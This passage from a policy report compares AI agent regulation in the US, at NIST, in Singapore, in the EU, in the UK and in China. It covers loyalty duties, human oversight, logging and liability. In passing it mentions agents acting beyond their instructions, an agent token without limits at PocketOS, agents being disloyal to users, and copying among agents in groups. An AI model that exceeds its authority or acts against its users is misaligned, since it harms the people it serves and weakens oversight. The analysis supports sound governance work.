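The FTC could also rely on private certifiers, whose approval would create a presumption that an agent complied. A certifier would not be allowed to get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. This rule reduces the risk of another TRUSTe but doesn't remove it, because three providers could each supply a third of a certifier's income, and all three would want lenient checks.

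The bill has made little visible progress. The official version, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists only one sponsor, Warner, a Democrat in a Republican-majority Senate. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day he introduced it. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Warner would probably have to introduce it again.

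### What NIST has published

The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to identify open technical standards for agents, or to write model standards where none exist. The standards would cover limited and revocable grants of authority, checks on an agent's identity and registration, immediate notice of cancellation, and auditable records. The draft does not require platforms to adopt them, though the FTC could presumably require this in its regulations.

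NIST has already begun similar work without the bill. Its December 2025 draft cybersecurity profile for AI covers how to secure AI systems, use them for defence and resist attacks that use them. According to the law firm Baker Botts, NIST acknowledged gaps in the draft's coverage of agents and asked for comments by 30 January 2026.

The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) followed on 5 February. It proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, with comments due by 2 April. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the project would examine how to authenticate agents and control what they may do inside businesses. NIST staff have since written about the subject on the agency's blog. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong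 identity foundation in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

NIST's wider *AI Agent Standards Initiative* supports industry-led standards and produces voluntary guidelines. Pillsbury notes that such nonbinding work often influences regulators and government purchasing. A bank might therefore have to adopt NIST's methods to satisfy its supervisor or win a public contract. But NIST's identity work does not address loyalty.

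### Singapore's advice to organisations

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The framework is for organisations that build or use agents. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

Under the framework, before an organisation switches an agent on, it should decide whether the task suits an agent, then limit the agent's autonomy and access to tools and data. A shop's stock agent might have permission to read sales figures and prepare orders but not to change bank details, a kind of limit that PocketOS's token lacked.

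Next, the organisation should make particular people responsible. The framework divides responsibility among its managers, technical teams and users, and recommends settling the duties of outside suppliers too. People should approve actions at defined checkpoints, especially high-stakes or irreversible actions such as payments or permanent deletions. Because people may approve requests too readily, the framework also recommends training the reviewers and checking that their oversight works.

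Organisations should test agents before release and monitor them afterwards. They should also help users to act responsibly. Customers need to know that they are dealing with an agent and what it can do. Employees who work with agents also need training, and should keep the skills to do the job themselves, such as checking an invoice, so that they can catch the agent's mistakes.

The framework fits the evidence on approval fatigue better than a rule requiring a person to approve everything. But it relies on the organisation wanting good oversight. It offers little to a customer when the agent's maker profits from the agent being disloyal to them, and nobody can enforce it as it stands.

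### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The EU AI Act broadly defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, which easily includes AI agents. But the strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, mainly AI used as a safety component in regulated products and AI used for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to education. An agent that sorts job applications will usually be high-risk. Spending large sums does not by itself make an agent high-risk, so one that buys umbrellas will not qualify.

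Most duties for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Anyone who has to comply should check the consolidated text of the Act for the current dates.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, though a stop button would have come too late for PocketOS. The safeguards must match the system's risks and autonomy, so a more independent agent needs stronger ones. The article does not require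 a person to approve each action, which is sensible given how people treat repeated approval requests.

Article 25 covers responsibility along the supply chain. Suppose a café owner asks a general-purpose agent to rank 40 job applicants, a use its developer may never have intended. If the owner changes the agent's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the owner legally becomes its "provider" and must assess risks, prepare technical documents and show that the system complies. The article was easier to apply when changing a system's purpose took an engineering project, whereas a user might now change an agent's purpose with a one-sentence request.

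The original developer normally has to give the new provider information and technical help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A large developer could therefore ban recruitment in its terms and leave the full burden on the café owner, who is much less able to test the agent. That reverses Kolt's principle that liability should fall on those who can prevent harm.

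Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting and analysing data on their performance after sale. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how a system interacts with other AI systems. That requirement suits agents well, because testing one agent alone would not have revealed the copying that Vaid found in groups. But a provider may have trouble monitoring agents that run on its customers' computers, and it has little access to the inner workings of another company's agent. Other articles require automatic logs, which providers and deployers must generally keep for at least six months.

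The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models started to apply in August 2025. Under the voluntary code of practice for these developers, makers of the most powerful models should assess the risk of loss of control. Such assessments could catch dangerous tendencies before anyone builds an agent on the model, but the code doesn't create a duty to the person who later uses the agent. People who use AI for purely personal purposes also have no duties as deployers, so the Act requires almost nothing of someone who releases an agent from a home computer as a hobby.

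### The United Kingdom and China

Britain has no general AI statute like the EU's, and its regulators apply existing law to agents. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses whose agents deal with customers. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its agent much as it is for its staff, even if another company supplied the software. The authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

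In a January 2026 report on agents and personal data, the Information Commissioner's Office made clear that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use such data. The report was a study of the technology, not formal guidance. British law also lets people ask for human intervention when software alone makes a significant decision about them. These rules mostly concern agents that businesses use on people. They do less for consumers who use their own agents, unless the agent's supplier misled them.

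China's interim measures on generative AI make the provider of a public service legally responsible, as the producer, for the content the service generates. They don't cover a company that uses such a system only internally. Other Chinese laws cover some of what the measures leave out. If a party uses an automated system to make a contract, the E-Commerce Law binds that party to it. The data protection law lets people refuse a decision made solely by software if it has a major effect on their rights. Network operators must also keep certain logs for at least six months.

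### How do the rules compare?

| | US AI AGENT Act (bill) | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Singapore (voluntary) | UK law and guidance | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The user gives a limited grant and can cancel it | No rule on what an agent may do for its user | The organisation limits tools, data and autonomy | Ordinary contract and agency law | Automated contracts bind the system's user |
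| Loyalty | A duty to the user that nobody can waive | No general duty, but a ban on seriously harmful manipulation | No legal duty | No general duty, but bans on misleading consumers | No general duty |
| Records | Actions, for the user to see | Automatic logs | Monitoring and logs | Mainly data protection records | Network logs |
| Human oversight | The user can cancel, but need not approve actions | Required by design | Checkpoints for important actions | Intervention in some significant decisions | A right to refuse some automated decisions |
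| Who answers for harm | The provider, mainly to the FTC | Providers and deployers, to regulators | The organisation, under existing law | The business that uses the agent | The service provider, for generated content |

Only the American bill would impose a general duty of loyalty, and it is not law. Until a legislature passes something similar, hidden commissions fall mostly under laws on misleading advertising.

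The EU Act and Singapore's framework are stronger on human oversight, but neither settles who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. Regulators can fine a company under the EU Act, but a fine does not compensate victims. California's AB 316 and the EU's Product Liability Directive help only some victims.

Chains of agents are also largely unregulated. The American bill would control when an agent may pass on its authority, and Article 72 covers some interactions between systems, but none of these measures requires a continuous record linking the last agent in a chain to the first user. If a supplier's agent and a shop's agent agree on a bad contract through three subagents, each company may comply with the law while logging only its own part of the chain.

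Third parties have the least protection. The EU Act requires developers to ensure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an AI system, but knowing this did not help him find its operator.
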